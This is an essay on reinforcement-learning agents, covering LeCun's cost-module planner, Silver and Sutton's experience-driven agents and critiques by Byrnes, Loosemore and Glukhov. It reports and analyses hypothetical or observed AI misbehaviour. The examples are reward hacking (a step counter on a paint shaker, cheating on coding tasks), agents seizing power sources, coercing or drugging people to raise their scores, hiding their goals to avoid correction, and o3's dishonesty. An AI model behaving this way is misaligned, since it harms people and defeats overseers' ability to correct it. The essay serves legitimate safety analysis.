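David Silver and Richard Sutton want to build agents that learn nearly everything by RL. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, wants to use as little RL as possible, but his agents would still choose actions using a score that somebody has to specify. All three doubt that language models will reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger. Steven Byrnes shares that doubt and thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe score for the agents that would replace language models.

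### LeCun's planning agent

In 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to language models, with pretraining as the cake, but notes that RL may now use enough computing power to be more than a cherry. LeCun's main complaint about RL is that it needs too much practice. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems have needed millions of RL trials in simulation.

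LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that learns how the world works mostly by watching it, and then uses that knowledge to plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts what would follow from each action.
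- The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is.
- The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

To plan $T$ steps ahead, the actor looks for the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

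Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model and $C$ is the cost. Suppose a robot has to carry soup across a kitchen, where each unit of energy adds 1 to the cost and a spill adds 20. Walking fast uses 1 unit of energy and has a 10% chance of a spill, so its expected cost is 3. Walking slowly uses 2 units and never causes a spill, so its cost is 2. The robot chooses to walk slowly, even though it has never spilled soup. It takes the first step of the plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

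An RL agent without a world model would have to learn this from actual spills. LeCun's agent can also improve a plan without testing alternatives at random, because it can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost.

A world model that predicted every pixel would waste most of its computation. A driver has to predict what other cars will do but not how the leaves on roadside trees will move. LeCun therefore uses a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one network summarises a stretch of video, another summarises the next stretch, and a predictor learns to predict the second summary from the first. If the networks were trained only to make the summaries predictable, they could succeed by giving every video the same summary, so training also pushes the summaries to hold as much information as possible.

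Several such models can work at different levels of detail. A high-level one might predict that a cook will mix the flour, milk and eggs, while a low-level one predicts the movement of the ladle over the next second. The high-level plan provides subgoals for the low-level plan.

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the plan that minimises $C$ also maximises $-C$. LeCun divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes, and a trainable part, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes the trainable part as "equivalent to a critic in RL". The intrinsic cost corresponds to the reward function and the trainable part to the value function. LeCun's design reduces trial and error, but it still needs the equivalent of a reward function.

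The results so far are modest. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2, a Meta model of this type, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. Agents that plan by simulating outcomes can still do only fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build more general world models.

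Other companies build world models that generate pictures. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an interactive scene where an agent can walk and jump for a few minutes but do little else. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey makes such models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. None of these results tests LeCun's cost module. Moving an object on command is a simple goal that a person supplies, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if it had to follow fixed, built-in drives for years.

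### What should the cost module contain?

LeCun's paper gives little detail about what should determine the agent's intrinsic cost. It suggests that pain, low energy reserves and dangerous heat should raise the cost, and that new experiences, human company and signs of joy in people nearby should lower it. LeCun wants the cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that some of these drives would turn an agent against its users. If an agent wants a full battery and realises that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to find a power supply that nobody else controls. Curiosity has a similar effect if people might not give the agent enough new things to explore. A designer could leave curiosity out, but the agent may need it to learn.

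LeCun hopes social drives will make the agent kind. His paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes worked out a plausible version. People would rate video frames for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A model would learn to predict these ratings, and the designer would then freeze the model and put it in the cost module. The agent could then get excellent scores for joy, company and praise by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't claim the agent would necessarily do this, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't do something similar.

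This design depends on two learned models that may fail in unfamiliar situations. The frozen model has to rate scenes unlike any people labelled, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. The actor also searches for plans with a low predicted cost, so it will tend to find cases where either model is wrong. Gao and colleagues measured the same effect when they optimised answers against a reward model.

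One reader objected that the cost module would take the world model's summaries as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the frozen cost module more reliable but would make labelling harder, since people would have to rate internal states they can't easily interpret. The summaries would also change as the world model kept learning, while the cost module would stay the same.

LeCun meant the paper as a sketch, and it leaves out the part that RL designers also find hardest. Making the cost immutable would protect it from the agent, but would also stop people from correcting a mistake in it. Armstrong and colleagues found the same conflict in learned rewards.

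### The era of experience

In the 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They think language-model developers have neglected useful parts of RL. For example, human judgements in RLHF replace the value estimates an agent could learn for itself, and human data reduces the need to explore.

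Their agents would get reward from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits, error rates or energy use. Since an agent that pursued only one of these would be hard to steer, they suggest letting the user shape the reward. Byrnes quotes their plan, which works roughly like this:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combines relevant measurements into one number. For fitness, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
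3. The agent learns by RL to increase that number.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements.

The agent optimises measurements, and the network optimises the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect that this arrangement could let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of independent learning.

Suppose the reward for a day is 0.5 points per thousand steps plus 1 point per hour of sleep. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the value of an hour's sleep to 4 points.

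| What the agent brings about | Recorded steps | Hours of sleep | Reward before feedback | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate routine | 6,000 | 8 | 11 | 35 |
| An exhausting routine | 16,000 | 5 | 13 | 28 |
| The step counter attached to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 58 | 82 |

The feedback fixes the first mistake, since the moderate routine now scores higher than the exhausting one. But Byrnes's example of the paint shaker scores highest both before and after the feedback. If the user objects to that too, the network can reduce the value of a step, but then the agent has less reason to encourage walking. Byrnes thinks every combination of such measurements would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous. With 100 measurements, the network would be choosing from what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

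Silver discussed this kind of problem on a DeepMind podcast. He argued that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that distress and satisfaction are also measurements, so an agent could raise its score by coercing people or altering their feelings. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that using an AI model to judge the agent wouldn't solve this. If a resourceful person were paid for years to get high scores from an AI judge, he expects she would become very good at tricking it.

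These objections matter most for an agent that can avoid correction. Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix today's RL agents by watching what they do, changing the reward and training them again. He expects this to fail once an agent can predict the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its goals. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

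Anthropic's experiment with Hacker-Opus supports the claim that flawed rewards can make an agent dangerous. But Hacker-Opus didn't try to preserve itself, so the experiment isn't evidence that such agents will resist correction.

Byrnes has also been too optimistic at times. In 2025, a reader suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. Byrnes replied that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 was a minor problem that AI companies would probably fix very soon without new ideas. A year later, models still often cheated on coding tasks.

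Sutton replied on X within a day of Byrnes's essay, and Byrnes responded there. In an earlier talk, Sutton had asked whether the threat comes from AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or from what people project onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton predict future agents' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about the agents' goals in the same way.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

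Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. Language models stop learning when their developers release them. Sutton thinks fluent use of language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

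They reject training on synthetic data because people have to decide which data is good. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a developer would need an expert who already knew how to do it. Javed does want agents to learn in simulators, but the agents would build these simulators from their own experience and correct them when a prediction fails.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from a new example damages what a network has already learned. Oak Lab plans to combine two remedies. One is to give each parameter its own learning rate and have the network learn these rates, so that a new example changes most parameters very little. The other is to keep adding units with random parameters, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but the two founders have yet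 to combine the remedies, which they hope to do over the next couple of years.

EfficientZero learns a model and then plans with it in Atari games, although Sutton also says that nobody in the field has built an agent that does this. Javed makes the narrower and more defensible claim that agents don't yet plan with concepts they have discovered for themselves, as elite athletes do when they invent names for particular movements.

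Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and raised over $1 billion in April for a company called Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet. He wants superintelligence to emerge from experience and play, without imitating human data. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned board games without studying human games. But the rules of a board game provide unlimited practice and an exact score. Silver will need another source of both for work outside games, because settings such as hospitals provide neither.

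Leaving out human data would also make the reward more important for safety. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models seem to pick up roughly normal human values from text, and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising them before agents that learn from scratch. Byrnes attributes the difference to pretraining, which trains a model to write what it observes people writing. An RL agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns only that queueing gets ice cream. It has no reason to queue unless its reward already makes it want ice cream or to follow social norms.

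### Learning to drive

Byrnes expects the field to return to RL agents because he thinks the human brain is one. As part of his case, he compares learner drivers with self-driving cars. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that people can learn to drive with a week of practice, even though the brain's design is 100,000 years older than the car, while teaching an AI system to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

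The readers who instead credited experience and road design have a strong case. Evolution shaped human vision and movement, and a 16-year-old has spent roughly 90,000 hours awake, many of them around cars. Early motorists were experienced adults, but they drove without the past century's improvements to roads, signs and vehicles, and they often drove in ways that would be unacceptable in a modern self-driving system.

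One reader added that an immigrant who speaks no English must learn English or Welsh before passing the British theory test, a requirement unrelated to reward.

The replies largely undermine the driving comparison as an argument for better reward functions. Byrnes can still use it to argue the narrower point that a brain can learn skills its designer never anticipated.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some respects and never match people in others. He said he was somewhat surprised by how powerful the models had become, but he still expected them to struggle more as tasks moved further from their training data. Later that year, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which makes his expectation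 harder to defend, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

Byrnes also argues that *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. In one reader's summary of the argument, RL may mainly teach a model when to use ways of reasoning it has already learned from people. Some of the experiments on small models fit this account, but in others RL led models to use new strategies.

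### Is reward the wrong place to start?

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, written around the time of AlphaGo, Richard Loosemore argues that RL will never control a generally intelligent system. He accepts that RL works on small problems with clear rewards, but claims that the computing power it needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He half-jokingly estimates that balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, while learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. He also notes that psychologists spent decades trying to explain human thought by reward and gave up.

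One of his examples is a student who solves an equation using L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus. He says that if RL explained this, the student would have had to find the rule by trying actions at random, including singing on the table. This is a fair objection to RL from scratch, but a pretrained language model is already much more likely to try L'Hôpital's rule than to sing, so RL has far fewer possibilities to search. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got much better at competition mathematics through RL on a pretrained model.

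Loosemore predicted that defenders of RL would have to add so much extra machinery that the machinery, rather than RL, would be responsible for the system's success. Pretraining could be seen as that machinery. *RL in Name Only?* makes a similar argument about RL on language models. It points out that the usual mathematical description treats the state as little more than the model's own previous actions, and concludes that the RL apparatus isn't needed. That description fits a model answering a maths question better than a coding agent, whose state also includes the output of its commands. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o suggests that what developers add after pretraining matters a great deal, even if RL accounts for only part of the gap.

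Loosemore also objects that it is hard to see how a reward could strengthen the right decisions when it arrives long after them. A student, for example, may endure years of poverty at university for a job that comes a decade later. A reader replied that an RL agent can learn to predict future reward and act on the prediction, and that nothing limits such predictions to the short term. RL on language models has shown that one score can guide tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, but not that an agent can learn from results that take ten years to arrive, because developers need many attempts at each task.

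Loosemore concluded that dangerous AI systems controlled by RL are a fiction and that research on them should lose its funding. Of his conclusions, this one has held up worst. RL in flawed environments made Hacker-Opus dangerous, although it isn't the pure RL system he had in mind, since it combined pretraining with RL.

Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, makes a different case in *Reward is not enough*, his 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues. He distinguishes optimisation from invention with an example from communications. Sending a message $N$ times makes errors less likely but costs more, so the value of repetition is roughly

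$$R(N)=-\alpha f^N-\beta N$$

Here $f$ is the chance of an error in one transmission, $\alpha$ is the harm an error does and $\beta$ is the penalty for each transmission. With $f=0.1$, $\alpha=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1$, an optimiser can find that the best choice is to send the message three times. But engineers found a much better method, which sends each block of data once with a short summary that lets the receiver detect and repair errors. Glukhov argues that adjusting $N$ never leads to this idea, and that only people invent such things.

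The claim about people no longer holds, because AI systems produced mathematical proofs in 2026. But those systems had learned from human mathematics before RL began, so they don't show that an agent could invent such methods from reward alone. Glukhov's point about adjusting $N$ still holds, because a search can't find a solution that its designer has left out of the options.

He also argues that reward is a poor explanation of human behaviour. Many people start companies even though the typical founder can expect to gain little, and many criminals would earn more from legal work. This counts against Silver and colleagues' explanation of natural intelligence, but it has less bearing on whether engineers can build useful agents with RL.

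Two of Glukhov's objections remain largely unanswered. Real tasks involve gains and losses with no common unit, such as a social network's revenue and the quality of what it shows people, so someone outside the agent has to decide how to weigh them. Developers who train language models on rubrics still make that decision when they choose how much each criterion counts. Commitment is also hard to express as reward, because people keep promises and stay in friendships even when doing otherwise would benefit them more. A designer could reward an agent for keeping its promises, but would have to specify when breaking one is justified.

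Glukhov suggests describing an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions instead of its states, actions and rewards. The designer would still have to choose the desires and set limits on them. Similarly, Christiano expected reward engineering to remain useful whatever methods replaced RL.
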